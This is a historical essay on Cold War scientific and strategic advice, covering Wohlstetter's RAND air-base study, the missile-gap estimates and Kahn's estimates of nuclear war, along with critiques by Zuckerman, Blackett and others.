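The political scientist Warner Schilling interviewed participants in the hydrogen bomb decision and then examined the habits scientists brought to policy in general. In *Scientists, Foreign Policy, and Politics* (1962), he wrote that scientists tended to prefer a dramatic new weapon to improvements in an old one, and to pursue a technology because it was elegant. They were also prone to naive utopianism or naive belligerence, expecting reason to settle conflicts between states or turning too quickly to force when it did not.

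Schilling used the term "whole problem approach" for the scientists' insistence on knowing why an official wanted something before working on it. Whenever officials said the reason was Washington's business, one wartime radar researcher worked on something else until they explained. General Groves disliked the habit and compartmentalized his scientists' work because he feared they would otherwise be "frittering from one thing to another."

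But the habit of going beyond the question could be extremely valuable. In 1935 a British committee asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could destroy aircraft or their crews. He answered that they apparently could not, but that they might help with the defenders' first problem, which was finding the aircraft. His suggestion led to British radar.

In "Scientists, Seers and Strategy," published in *Foreign Affairs* in 1963, Albert Wohlstetter denied that knowledge of physics gave anyone authority on strategy. How an enemy will respond to a new weapon and whether a bomber force can survive an attack are not questions in physics, and a physicist has to study them like anyone else. In another article that year, which Zarate and Sokolski quote, Wohlstetter advised skepticism whenever "sweeping predictions on any subject come tied to a prescription." He had in mind both those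 who said America must destroy the Russians or be destroyed and those who said it must disarm or face annihilation. Szilard had written in 1962 that the chances of getting through the next ten years without war were slim.

In his 1968 letter, Wohlstetter supports the charge by citing a specific mistake. In September 1944 a committee of project scientists had described nuclear war in two ways. In one, two countries destroyed each other's cities, a day apart. In the other, two men with machine guns faced each other in a room 100 feet square, and whoever fired first survived. The pictures conflict because striking first decides the duel but gains a country little if its bombs fall only on cities. Wohlstetter found physicists using both for more than two years without noticing the conflict.

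Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought retaliation would become impossible when a country had about 300,000 bombs, because each could devastate ten square miles and the United States covers about three million. But an attacker did not need to hit every square mile to prevent retaliation. As late as 1956, the American bomber force had fewer than thirty home bases.

Wohlstetter was not a neutral judge, since his reputation rested on having seen what the physicists missed. But he acknowledged that they had come closer than Brodie and Viner, who mostly assumed that the retaliating force would be safe.

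### Zuckerman's reply

Zuckerman, who had trained in anatomy and advised Allied air commanders during the war, made the opposite case in his review of *Counsels of War*, Gregg Herken's history of American nuclear advisers. He thought Herken had glamorized "armchair strategists" at RAND who had almost no effect on events. Engineers developed the hydrogen bomb and the ballistic missile without their help, and the strategists who found an audience usually told their military, political or industrial patrons what they wanted to hear. Zuckerman preferred "pragmatic scientists who knew the hard nuclear realities," such as Bethe, Rabi and Jerome Wiesner. He wrote that they understood that nuclear weapons were too destructive to control in war and were useful only for deterring others from using them.

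McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, gave a calmer reason to listen to scientists. He argued in *Scientific Advice And Presidential Choice* that wisdom about nuclear arms requires respect for what is physically possible, which nobody can understand without science. The Geneva talks are a good example, since politicians could not have discovered for themselves that a cavity might hide an explosion.

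Zuckerman claimed much more than this. In the letters The New York Review of Books printed that November, Herken replied that Zuckerman had defined "expert" to include only himself and a few people he admired. Wohlstetter wrote that his team's qualifications compared well with those Zuckerman had brought to choosing bombing targets, which were medical training and a study of the sex life of apes. Zuckerman answered that his commanders had waited until he had learned what happened in real operations, and asked how years in industrial quality control had prepared Wohlstetter for strategy.

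Zuckerman's case about influence was weak. He admitted that until he read Herken he had never heard of Wohlstetter's study of air bases, which was written in secret for the Air Force. The journalist Thomas Powers, who shared some of Zuckerman's doubts, suggested that the strategists had mainly influenced defense secretaries who needed language to explain their weapons publicly.

Zuckerman's criticism of the strategists' reasoning was stronger. He quoted the British physicist Patrick Blackett, who had complained that Western theorists planned against everything the Soviet Union could do but expected Soviet planners to trust Western intentions. Blackett called it absurd to think that Soviet planners would rely on the West's flattering view of its own morals, an objection that required no knowledge of physics.

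The historian Benjamin Wilson is also skeptical of Zuckerman's heroes. In the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), Wilson discusses the American myth of the independent scientist who saves society from itself. According to the subtitle of his book on these advisers, they "ended up serving the military-industrial complex."

The physicists and the RAND strategists did overlap. Ramos (2022), in *The Importance of Professional Nuclear Policy Analysis*, notes that Kahn spent enough time at the Livermore weapons laboratory to have an office there, and Latter and von Neumann also belonged to both groups. But Brodie, Schelling and Wohlstetter did not build bombs, and Franck, Szilard and Bethe did not make their names at RAND. The precedent argument often overlooks this difference and treats "the civilians" as a single group whose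 successes support anyone with technical knowledge. Wohlstetter earned his standing by studying bomber operations, and he explicitly denied that building a weapon could substitute for such study. An AI researcher who claims standing from technical knowledge has a closer precedent in Franck's forecast of the Soviet bomb, but also in the Geneva experts' five-kiloton threshold.

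## The 1950 bomber study and the 1954 air-base study

Much of Albert Wohlstetter's authority came from one study of where the US Air Force should keep its bombers. He and three colleagues at RAND worked on it from 1951 to 1954, and it is probably the strongest case of civilians seeing a military danger that officers had missed. RAND had already used the same method, systems analysis, in a 1950 study of bomber design, but the Air Force rejected the result. Comparing the two studies helps separate what the method contributed from what depended on the question and the client.

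### How systems analysis works

Wartime operations research had worked with existing equipment, but RAND's analysts wanted to compare aircraft and defenses that would not exist for several years, so they had many more choices to consider. Edwin Paxson, the mathematician who led the bomber study, called this broader approach systems analysis. Hitch and Enthoven later brought the method to McNamara's Pentagon.

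An analyst starts with an objective, such as destroying a particular set of factories, and lists different ways of achieving it. Each alternative has to be a complete system. A bomber needs crews, fuel, tankers and bases, so its cost has to include buying and running all of these for several years. The analyst then builds a model, a set of calculations that estimates what each system would achieve against an enemy who fights back, and ranks the results by a criterion, usually the lowest cost for a fixed objective or the most damage for a fixed budget. Finally, the analyst changes the assumptions to see whether the ranking changes, because a system that ranks first only if the enemy has exactly 30 bombs is a poor choice.

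According to RAND's *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, asking a fruitful question, devising good alternatives and interpreting the results matter much more than working the model. The mathematics still gets most of the attention.

An invented example shows how the choice of criterion can change which bomber looks better. Suppose a propeller bomber costs $2 million and a jet costs $4 million, and that defenses shoot down 20% of the propeller planes and 10% of the jets on the way to their targets. With $200 million, the Air Force could buy 100 propeller planes, of which 80 would get through, or 50 jets, of which 45 would get through. The propeller planes look much better by that measure, but the Air Force would lose 20 crews instead of five. If planners count each lost crew as a loss of more than $14 million, the jets cost less per bomber that gets through.

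### Paxson's bomber study

Paxson's study compared bombers for an attack on the Soviet Union by the damage they could do per dollar. By the usual account, it favored large numbers of fairly cheap turboprops, which use jet engines to turn propellers. The Air Force wanted fast, high-flying jets, and Boeing had already redesigned the planned B-52 as a jet in October 1948. Air Force leaders, many of them former pilots, also objected that the calculation left out airmen's deaths. They rejected the advice and bought the B-52.

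The officers' judgment has held up well. The B-52 entered service in 1955 and was still flying more than seventy years later, although nobody in 1950 could have chosen it for that reason. Paxson's team could calculate the cost of an aircraft more carefully than most officers could, but the officers knew of things the calculation left out.

In his 1968 letter, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter points out a different omission in the version of the bomber analysis that Edward Quade, Richard Schamberg and Robert Specht wrote up in September 1950. They had matched American bombers against Soviet fighters and missiles, but had not considered whether a Soviet attack would destroy the bombers before they took off. RAND's air-defense studies of the early 1950s matched Soviet bombers against American defenses. They treated attacks on American bomber bases as an addition to a raid on cities,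 and never included a surprise attack designed to destroy the bombers.

Wohlstetter thought highly of these air-defense studies and used their data, but they did not combine offense and defense in a single analysis, with each side attacking the other's bombers. RAND's analysts eventually taught this combined approach. RAND's *Techniques of Systems Analysis* outlines a textbook with separate chapters on designing the offense and the defense, followed by one called "The Two-Sided War."

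### From cheap bases to bases that would survive

The base study began in the summer of 1951, when the Air Staff, the Air Force's headquarters staff, wanted help choosing and using overseas bases at the lowest cost. Wohlstetter worked on it with the economists Fred Hoffman and Henry Rowen and the aeronautical engineer Robert Lutz.

*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954, RAND report R-266) started from the Air Force's plans for 1956. The main bomber would be the B-47, and the force would have about 1,600 of them, including reconnaissance versions. The B-47's combat radius of about 1,750 nautical miles was too short for it to fly from the United States to Soviet targets and back without refueling. Strategic Air Command (SAC) would therefore keep most of its B-47s on about 30 American bases in peacetime and move nearly all the combat-ready ones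 overseas when war began. They would fly from bases in countries such as Britain and French Morocco, returning there between raids.

Judged on distance alone, this plan made good sense. Tankers could extend a B-47's reach, but each additional stretch cost more than the last. At a radius of 3,600 nautical miles, a B-47 system with tankers cost three times as much as one at 1,750 miles without them, and at 5,200 miles it cost ten times as much. Bases around the edge of the Soviet Union also allowed attacks from several directions, so Soviet fighters would have to spread out.

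But every planned overseas operating base was within range of Soviet medium bombers, and a third were within range of light ones. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, where radar coverage was poor. A cheap base was a bad investment if a single atomic bomb could destroy the aircraft on it, so Wohlstetter's team began comparing whole basing systems by what they could still do under attack.

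The bombers in the United States were also in danger. Wohlstetter explains in his letter that SAC had put most of its bases in the South and West, where the weather suited training, while the warning radars mainly protected cities and industry in the Northeast. Many aircraft were partly dismantled for maintenance. With a day or two of notice, crews could get most of the force ready, but they could launch very little of it in the first six hours. The team estimated that a Soviet attack with 120 bombs could destroy 75% to 85% of the medium bombers based at home. With adequate warning, SAC could fly most of them away and keep the loss below 20%.

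The importance of this difference is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose a country has 500 bombers and a surprise attack destroys 80% of them, leaving 100. Three-quarters of the survivors are ready to fly, and half of those get through the enemy's defenses:

500 × 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 37.5, or about 37 bombers.

If better warning reduces the loss on the ground to 30%, 350 bombers survive and the result is very different:

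500 × 0.70 × 0.75 × 0.50 = 131.25, or about 131 bombers.

The country has more than tripled its ability to retaliate without buying another bomber. If it still lost 80% of its bombers on the ground, it would need 1,750 of them to get the same result. Without protection on the ground, only 75 bombers would get through even if they evaded enemy defenses perfectly. Paxson's team had studied the flight to the target, but by 1956 more bombers might be lost before takeoff than in flight.

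### Comparing the basing systems

The team calculated the three-year cost of destroying the same set of Soviet industrial targets under each basing system, assuming that the Soviet Union struck first. The Soviet attack used 30 atomic bombs against SAC in the low case, about 120 in the moderate case and 240 in the high case. The costs below are in billions of dollars and exclude equipment the Air Force already had. The last column is the number of extra B-47s needed to replace losses on the ground in the moderate case.

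| Basing system | Low | Moderate | High | B-47s to replace ground losses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| US bases, refueling on the ground overseas | 18.3 | 22.3 | 30.2 | 395 |
| US bases, refueling only in the air | 36.0 | 41.8 | 59.6 | 256 |
| Forward overseas bases with added defenses | 28.4 | 42.5 | 59.8 | 1,500 |
| Overseas bases farther from the Soviet border | 32.0 | 50.2 | – | 980 |
| Bases in Labrador and Newfoundland | 50.5 | 73.6 | – | 720 |

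Forward bases cost less than refueling entirely in the air if the Soviet Union used few bombs, but their costs rose quickly as the attack grew. The high case put them at a particular disadvantage because it assumed that Soviet bombers would strike twice for every American strike from forward bases. The original Air Force plan would have done worse than the forward system in the table, because that system already had more radar, fighters and blast protection.

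Moving the bases only part of the way back was a poor compromise. Greater distance would reduce the number of raids an enemy could fly, which was useful against ordinary explosives, but one atomic raid might be enough. The bases would still lie outside the American warning network, so their bombers could not escape in time, and the Air Force would also have to pay for more tankers.

The team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas airfields only to refuel. A bomber would spend two or three hours on the ground at a field close to Soviet territory. SAC could vary the fields it used, send feints and put out dummy B-47s, so an enemy would often waste bombs on empty runways. Burying or spreading out the fuel tanks and protecting other equipment would cost about $10 million per base. At the U.S. bases, the team wanted the warning system to trigger an evacuation automatically,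 at a lower level of alarm than air-defense commanders needed for a full alert. It also wanted a skeleton crew always on hand at bases that would get little warning.

Supporters of forward bases had a good counterargument because bombers with less distance to fly could attack more often. Wohlstetter and Rowen (1952), in *Campaign Time Pattern, Sortie Rate, and Base Location*, considered the possibility that an overseas force could make more than two and a half times as many strikes in a given period as the same force based at home, and noted that the Air Force gave such timing great weight. R-266 answered the argument by comparing forces of equal cost instead of equal size. Forward bases required so much spending on supplies, defenses and replacement aircraft that the home-based force could destroy targets faster, even if each forward bomber flew twice as often.

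At a cost of $40 billion and under a moderate Soviet attack, the recommended system could destroy 501 targets, compared with 165 for forward bases and 88 for refueling only in the air. If Soviet forces were stronger than expected, these figures fell to 265, 67 and 13. The team also tested the loss of every overseas refueling base, as might happen if allies withdrew permission. The bombers could still destroy 206 targets, but only by flying one-way missions. The ranking was therefore fairly robust to mistakes about Soviet strength and allied support.

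The conclusions of the 1954 air-base study held up less well if the bombers' purpose changed. The team compared ways of basing bombers that the Air Force had already chosen, mostly for attacks on Soviet industry. It did not consider whether a war should begin with such attacks, and it conceded that forward bases had advantages against moving armies. The distinction between first-strike and second-strike forces grew out of this study, and Wohlstetter later brought the argument to the public in "The Delicate Balance of Terror." But the study mainly judged basing systems by the cost of destroying factories. The protection it recommended would make deterrence more reliable whether or not attacking factories was a sensible way to fight a war.

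### More than ninety briefings

Wohlstetter wrote the 1968 letter to Michael Howard, a British military historian, to correct Howard's account of how nuclear strategy began. In the letter, he said the team knew its main conclusion by the start of 1952 and then spent fifteen months checking it and designing remedies. The team presented a summary to the Air Force on March 1, 1953.

The conclusions shocked even RAND's own managers. The team then gave more than 90 briefings, mainly to officers who specialized in the relevant plans and operations. A special Air Staff committee, with members from plans, logistics, operations and other departments, spent months reviewing the data and the reasoning. Wohlstetter recalled that the reviewing officers were "by no means eager to accept these painful conclusions."

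To persuade them, the team made its assumptions favorable to SAC. It showed that as few as 30 bombs of 40 kilotons could do terrible damage, although American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 400, many of them far more powerful. It also left some of the most alarming weaknesses out of the printed reports and the larger briefings. Hoffman joked that the analysts sometimes had to help SAC over one barrier so that they could knock it down at the next. A separate RAND team led by R. L. Belzer confirmed the findings about bases in the United States.

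The Air Force accepted some but not all of the principal recommendations. By April 1954 it was planning to fly some B-47 wings from the United States and refuel them at overseas bases, much as the team proposed. But the KC-135 jet tanker entered service in 1957, and refueling in the air became central to SAC's operations. The lasting result was the principle that planners should judge a nuclear force by what would survive an attack on it.

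In February 1954, two months before the full report came out, Wohlstetter and Hoffman (1954) warned in *Defending a Strategic Force After 1960* that the remedies would be "entirely ineffective" against intercontinental missiles, which would arrive with almost no warning. They proposed hardened shelters for the 1960s instead.

### How much credit RAND deserves

Wohlstetter's letter makes a strong case for RAND. The Air Force, the Navy and the physicists had not recognized how vulnerable SAC was, and *The Absolute Weapon* had overlooked it too. He attributed this to habit rather than stupidity. SAC's planners were still asking the questions of World War II, when the hard part was getting bombers through to their targets, and RAND's earlier analysts had made the same mistake.

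But Wohlstetter was writing fifteen years later in defense of his own best-known achievement, and R-266 credits the Air Force with a larger role. SAC already planned to fly its bombers away from American bases if it received warning, and to operate its heavy bombers from home, using overseas bases as stopping points. Its plans included most of the overseas sites that the recommended system would need, and it had done some of the negotiating and construction. According to the report, the plans for medium bombers were changing because the Soviet Union was building more nuclear weapons.

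The Air Force had asked for this study too. According to RAND's background note to a later report, General Vandenberg, who had earlier let Brodie examine the target list, had the work sped up in 1952. This is hard to reconcile with the view that civilians forced the subject on an unwilling Air Force.

None of this evidence is quite neutral. The RAND team had good reason to be tactful in R-266, since a client accepts advice more easily if it seems to be heading that way already. The report dates the change in plans for medium bombers to early 1954, after the 1953 summary and while the team was presenting its findings. That timing somewhat supports the case for RAND's influence, but growing Soviet forces would have pushed the Air Force in the same direction.

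RAND probably identified the danger more clearly than anyone else, measured it and sped up the response. The Air Force supplied the question, the data and part of the solution. It might have reached similar plans without RAND, though perhaps several years later, and that delay could have mattered a great deal in a crisis.

The team estimated what Soviet forces could do in 1956, not what Soviet leaders wanted, so its work does not show how close the United States came to disaster. In a 1956 report, Wohlstetter's group wrote that they did not think a Soviet attack was imminent. Nobody can say whether better protection prevented an attack, but it made one less attractive and gave American leaders less reason to strike early for fear of losing their bombers.

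### The conditions behind the result

The studies needed classified data. Wohlstetter borrowed an argument from Patrick Blackett's wartime work on operations research. Blackett had listed 21 factors that affected air patrols against German submarines, including weather, crew fatigue and radar performance, and thought it absurd to predict the results from general principles. A nuclear attack on bomber bases involved even more factors. Without access to the real plans, the French writer Raymond Aron repeated a rumor that the B-47s used three or four hundred bases. SAC had fewer than thirty at home, so anyone who believed the rumor would have thought the force much safer than it was.

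Secrecy also kept independent critics from checking the numbers in R-266, though Air Force reviewers and other RAND analysts could. The report stayed classified until 1962 and did not become public until 1985. Wohlstetter pointed out that a security clearance did not guarantee good analysis.

Wohlstetter's team also benefited from asking a narrower question. Paxson's team had tried to identify the best bomber for a future war, which involved guesses about technology, tactics and the value of a crew's life. Wohlstetter's team did not try to choose an aircraft and warned readers not to treat the results as a comparison of bombers. Much of the uncertainty about the B-47's performance affected every basing system alike, so it mattered less to the ranking of those systems. The team also accounted for crews more explicitly, by requiring that they have an acceptable chance of survival.

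This narrower question suited the Air Force. The recommended system needed about as many bombers as the Air Force planned to buy and somewhat fewer tankers, and it kept the overseas sites. It challenged the existing war plan but not the Air Force's preferred airplane. The Air Force's interests may therefore explain some of the difference in how the two studies were received, and its acceptance of the second does not by itself prove that the analysis was better.

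The team was also able to spend almost three years getting from the first questions to the full report, and it drew on several other large RAND studies. Few officials facing a crisis could have waited that long, and few academics could have briefed the same operations staff dozens of times.

Most importantly, the Air Force could test the advice and reject it. It rejected the bomber Paxson proposed, and it accepted Wohlstetter's findings only after its own officers had spent months looking for mistakes in them. That scrutiny helped make the advice reliable, so the case supports listening to well-informed outsiders much more strongly than it supports deferring to them.

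## The missile gap and Herman Kahn's estimates of nuclear war

Albert Wohlstetter's air-base study drew on the Air Force's own data about its bases and aircraft. In the late 1950s, Wohlstetter and Herman Kahn took up questions for which nobody had comparable data: how large an attack the Soviet Union could soon make, and what would remain of a country after a nuclear war. Wohlstetter's main conclusion still held after most of the expected Soviet missiles turned out not to exist. Kahn's best-known table holds up much less well, although he had good reasons for asking the question it addressed.

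### The six hurdles

By 1958 many Western commentators believed that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible, because any attacker would be committing suicide. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) replied that deterrence was "not automatic." *Foreign Affairs* published a version in January 1959.

The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking the United States would be folly even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 missiles and the Americans had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter thought the bombers would probably never take off. Even if each had a strong shelter at a separate site, he put the chance of one surviving at about one in a million. This figure is easy to reconstruct. The attacker could aim a thousand missiles at each shelter. If each missile had only a 1.4% chance of destroying its target, the chance that all thousand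 would fail is 0.986 to the thousandth power, or slightly less than one in a million.

Surviving the attack was only part of the problem. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear:

1. It must operate for years in peacetime at an affordable cost, without serious accidents or false alarms.
2. It must survive the enemy's attack.
3. Leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order to the crews.
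4. The weapons must reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission.
5. They must get past fighters and antiaircraft missiles.
6. They must destroy their targets despite shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

The losses multiply, so if a force keeps 80% of its weapons at each of the last five hurdles, only about a third of them destroy their targets. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. Polaris submarines could hide from an attack, but an enemy might jam their communications or destroy the headquarters that sent their orders. Minuteman missiles were small, which made them easier to disperse but left less room for decoys to confuse enemy defenses.

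Wohlstetter used the list to criticize the Thor and Jupiter missiles that the United States was about to station in Europe as its answer to Sputnik. Crews could not keep the missiles fueled for long, they would have little warning so close to the Soviet Union, and press reports suggested that the sites would have no blast-resistant shelters. The missiles would be poor for retaliation but useful for a first strike, so he feared that they would provoke a war instead of deterring one. His judgment was good. The Jupiters in Turkey became a Soviet grievance, and the United States secretly agreed to remove them as part of the settlement of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis.

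### How dangerous was the Soviet Union?

The essay predicted a "vast increase" in the attack that Soviet forces could deliver with little warning, but it did not estimate how many missiles the Soviet Union had. It said that at critical moments in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter such an attack. Unlike the six hurdles, this was partly a forecast of what the Soviet Union would build.

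Wohlstetter also had to explain why Soviet leaders might accept whatever retaliation got through. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered "extremely well." Striking first might seem the smaller risk if Soviet leaders expected to lose considerably fewer people in a nuclear war and feared defeat in a smaller war, a revolt in Eastern Europe or an American attack.

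This part of the argument is weak because Soviet leaders had not chosen to lose 20 million people, and the country's recovery is little evidence of whether they would risk such losses again. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* reprints a 1960 estimate in which American analysts concluded that Soviet strategy aimed to avoid general nuclear war because its consequences would be intolerable. Wohlstetter thought nobody could judge the odds of an attack without saying what else Soviet leaders had to fear and how vulnerable American forces were, and he did not claim that an attack was likely.

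### Hundreds of expected missiles

American intelligence agencies were meanwhile trying to count Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) traces how the forecasts fell. The third figure below comes from a 1961 memo in a State Department volume.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM force |
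|---|---|
| December 1957 | Possibly 500 missiles by mid-1960 to mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |

Even the last estimate was too high. The space historian Dwayne Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, gives the number actually deployed as four.

Analysts had reliable information about Soviet missile tests but very little about production and deployment. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, an intelligence estimate from August 1960, admitted that analysts could not positively identify a single operational launch site away from the test range. It still laid out three possible programs that would give the Soviet Union 200, 400 or 700 launchers by mid-1963.

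Without direct evidence, the analysts relied partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want. They calculated how many missiles it would take to cripple SAC, but the answers varied too much to be useful as a forecast. The calculation resembled Wohlstetter's work on bomber bases. Although a base designer should assume that an enemy will exploit any weakness, a forecast of what the enemy will build also has to account for whether it can afford the weapons, whether they work well and whether it wants to attack at all. The first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, and American analysts concluded in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one.

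Some military professionals judged Soviet missile strength much better than others. The intelligence chiefs of the Army and Navy preferred the lowest of the three forecasts in 1960, and the Army's chief warned that dismissing the lack of evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation." According to a Department of Defense history, a working group chaired by an Army major reported in April 1960 that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational Soviet ICBM site. The Air Force's intelligence chief preferred the highest forecast. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, he still believed in September 1961 that there had been about 50 Soviet launchers that summer.

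Each service had an interest in its own estimate. A large Soviet missile force, for example, strengthened the Air Force's case for more money. But the overestimate was avoidable, since British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and produced more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs.

### The essay and the slogan

Senator John F. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. That October he said the Soviet Union would be "ahead of us in those very decisive weapons of war." The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that the United States never had fewer deployed ICBMs than the Soviet Union during the supposed gap. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged belief in the gap by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages."

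Wohlstetter objected to the idea of a missile gap in notes on Kennedy's speeches from about 1960, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint. He argued that it compared the two sides' missiles before an attack, when deterrence depended on what the victim would have left afterward. He also disliked the word "gap" because it suggested that the danger would soon pass.

But Wohlstetter shared much of the alarm. In the same notes, he endorsed Kennedy's call for several billion dollars a year in extra defense spending and rejected the Eisenhower administration's assurance that there would be no "deterrence gap," because he thought its plans for the 1960s were inadequate. In 1961, however, the Soviet Union's four ICBMs could not have destroyed SAC's bases, no matter how badly the Air Force had protected them. Soviet bombers and submarines posed a larger threat to the United States, as the September 1961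 estimate noted.

Other readers accepted only the parts of Wohlstetter's essay that supported their own views. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a preface to a reprint of the essay, concluded that American deterrent strength must be "overwhelming — not marginal," but disagreed with Wohlstetter's proposal to spend more on non-nuclear forces. The essay had warned against simply matching Soviet weapons, but it was frightening enough to help people who wanted to match them.

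The essay was therefore right about how to judge a nuclear force but too pessimistic about the balance in the early 1960s. Its way of judging a force did not depend on the number of Soviet missiles. Protecting the bombers would have been sensible even if the Soviets were still only planning to build ICBMs, because new shelters and warning systems take years to build.

### Wohlstetter's reply

The missile gap left many people with the impression that American officials always exaggerated Soviet strength. Wohlstetter challenged this in *Foreign Policy* in 1974, and a 1976 follow-up essay in Zarate and Sokolski's collection gives his evidence. He compared 51 forecasts that secretaries of defense had presented to Congress between 1962 and 1972 with the number of bombers and missiles the Soviet Union later deployed. Most forecasts gave a range. The middle of the range exceeded the actual number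 only twice, and the top reached it only nine times.

The errors in ICBM forecasts grew worse with time, but this was hard to see in the totals. If an analyst predicts every year that an enemy will add 10 missiles, and the enemy adds 100, then after nine years the enemy has 900. The analyst predicts 910 for the following year, and the true figure is 1,000. That forecast looks 91% accurate, but it misses 90 of the 100 new missiles. When Wohlstetter counted only silos that the Soviet Union had not yet begun at the time of each forecast, the predictions averaged about a third of what it built.

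The CIA history supports Wohlstetter, concluding that analysts underestimated Soviet ICBM launchers in the 1960s by about as many as they had overestimated them before, though the later error was a much smaller share of the total force. Wohlstetter also argued that analysts had made an offsetting mistake during the "gap" years by underestimating shorter-range missiles aimed at Europe. The official estimates partly support this. In August 1960 analysts expected about 250 launchers for such missiles in mid-1963, but a year later they expected 350 to 450.

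His reply is a good answer to the claim that the United States always overestimated its enemy, but it does not excuse the mistakes of 1957 to 1961 or explain why the Soviet Union built so many missiles afterward. The CIA's *Watching the Bear* observes that American analysts almost never considered whether Soviet programs were partly a response to American ones. If the large American buildup of the early 1960s encouraged the Soviet one, then the earlier overestimates helped produce the forces that analysts later underestimated.

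### Why Kahn wanted to study nuclear war

Kahn published *On Thermonuclear War* in 1960 and *Thinking About the Unthinkable* in 1962. Many readers were appalled. James Newman, reviewing the first book in *Scientific American*, called it "a moral tract on mass murder." When critics complained of icy rationality, Kahn asked whether they would prefer "a warm, human error." He argued that people had to discuss terrible things in order to prevent them, and said that prostitution rings had flourished in Victorian England partly because respectable people would not talk about them.

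Kahn argued that a nuclear war might happen even if every government wanted to avoid it, because of an accident or a crisis that leaders could not control. Preparations could then decide whether five million people died or fifty million. Someone who considers both outcomes the end of the world has no reason to build a fallout shelter, store food or look for a way to stop the war early. Wohlstetter agreed on this. His 1958 essay suggested that if a war began by accident, defenses might make the difference between 50 million and 120 million American survivors.

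Kahn also argued that nobody could understand deterrence without estimating the damage a war would do. *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (Kahn, 1960) distinguished between deterring a direct attack on the United States, using nuclear threats to deter extreme provocations elsewhere, and deterring smaller aggressions by making them unprofitable through limited responses. An American promise to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons relied on the second kind of deterrence. Its credibility depended on how many American deaths a president would accept. Kahn asked Americans for a figure, and most answers fell between 10 million and 60 million. A government that relied on the threat but refused to consider the number might have been bluffing without knowing it.

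Kahn did not think that more frightening weapons always made a country safer. He imagined a "doomsday machine," a computer connected to enough bombs to kill everyone on Earth, that would set them off automatically if the Soviet Union attacked. Such a machine would be a terrifying deterrent, and perhaps a cheap one, but a single failure would be irreparable. He used the example to show that people who relied on deterrence also needed to care about what happened if it failed.

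### The table of deaths and recovery

The best-known page of *On Thermonuclear War* has a table headed "Tragic but Distinguishable Postwar States." It pairs the number of American dead with the time the economy would need to recover.

| Deaths | Years to economic recovery |
|---:|---:|
| 2 million | 1 |
| 5 million | 2 |
| 10 million | 5 |
| 20 million | 10 |
| 40 million | 20 |
| 80 million | 50 |
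| 160 million | 100 |

Kahn was right that these would be very different disasters, but the recovery times in the second column are much harder to defend. They rise by about one year for every two million deaths. The United States had roughly 180 million inhabitants in 1960, so the last row describes a country that loses almost nine-tenths of its population and still recovers. The table has no point at which hospitals, transport, government or trade break down so badly that recovery stops.

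Kahn's optimism came largely from a RAND study of civil defense that he had led in 1958. He divided the United States into an "A country" of the 50 to 100 largest cities and a "B country" of small cities, towns and farms. If an attack destroyed the A country, he thought, the B country would have enough people, industry and skill to rebuild it. He openly stated his assumptions that the survivors would repair essential services quickly, that people would keep their habits of work and saving, and that effects the study had neglected would turn out to be unimportant.

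The last of these assumptions was broad. Kahn admitted that "we did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study." A country might cope with radioactive fallout if its trucks and hospitals still worked, or with ruined hospitals if its food was safe, but be unable to cope with all these problems at once.

A 1979 study by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, said that experts had not yet "properly formulated" the questions about national recovery, let alone answered them. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* reproduces the passage. The study gave Kahn some support, stating that a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy under favorable conditions. But it also said recovery would depend on whether the survivors could organize themselves, which Kahn had largely assumed.

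Kahn could not have known about nuclear winter. In 1983 American scientists calculated that smoke from burning cities could rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight and cool the ground for months. Farms far from any explosion would fail, including those in Kahn's B country. The National Security Archive cites a recent projection of five billion deaths worldwide, most of them from famine. Scientists still disagree about how much smoke a war would produce, but the serious possibility of global famine means Kahn was far too confident in his recovery times.

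Nuclear winter also weakens one of Wohlstetter's arguments. The French general Pierre Gallois had claimed that an attacker would not survive the fallout from its own weapons. Wohlstetter called this an error and suggested that long-lived fallout might cause about 20,000 extra deaths a year in a country of 200 million. He may have been right about fallout, but if a successful first strike set enough cities on fire, the attacker's own population could starve even without retaliation.

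### Blackett, Green and Rapoport

Patrick Blackett objected in 1961 that theorists of nuclear war, unlike the wartime analysts, could not check their calculations against real operations. Anatol Rapoport, a University of Michigan mathematician who studied game theory, made a related point in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the record of past fires, but there is no comparable record of nuclear crises from which to calculate the chance of war, so a figure such as 10% may express little more than its author's mood.

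Green, in *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, complained that Kahn gave death tolls from 2 million to 90 million for a "likely" attack and never explained how he had chosen his data. Another analyst therefore could not repeat the work. These objections are very damaging to Kahn's table, since no country had ever recovered from a nuclear war. Kahn could reply that he was showing how outcomes varied with preparations, but that does not explain where he got the recovery times.

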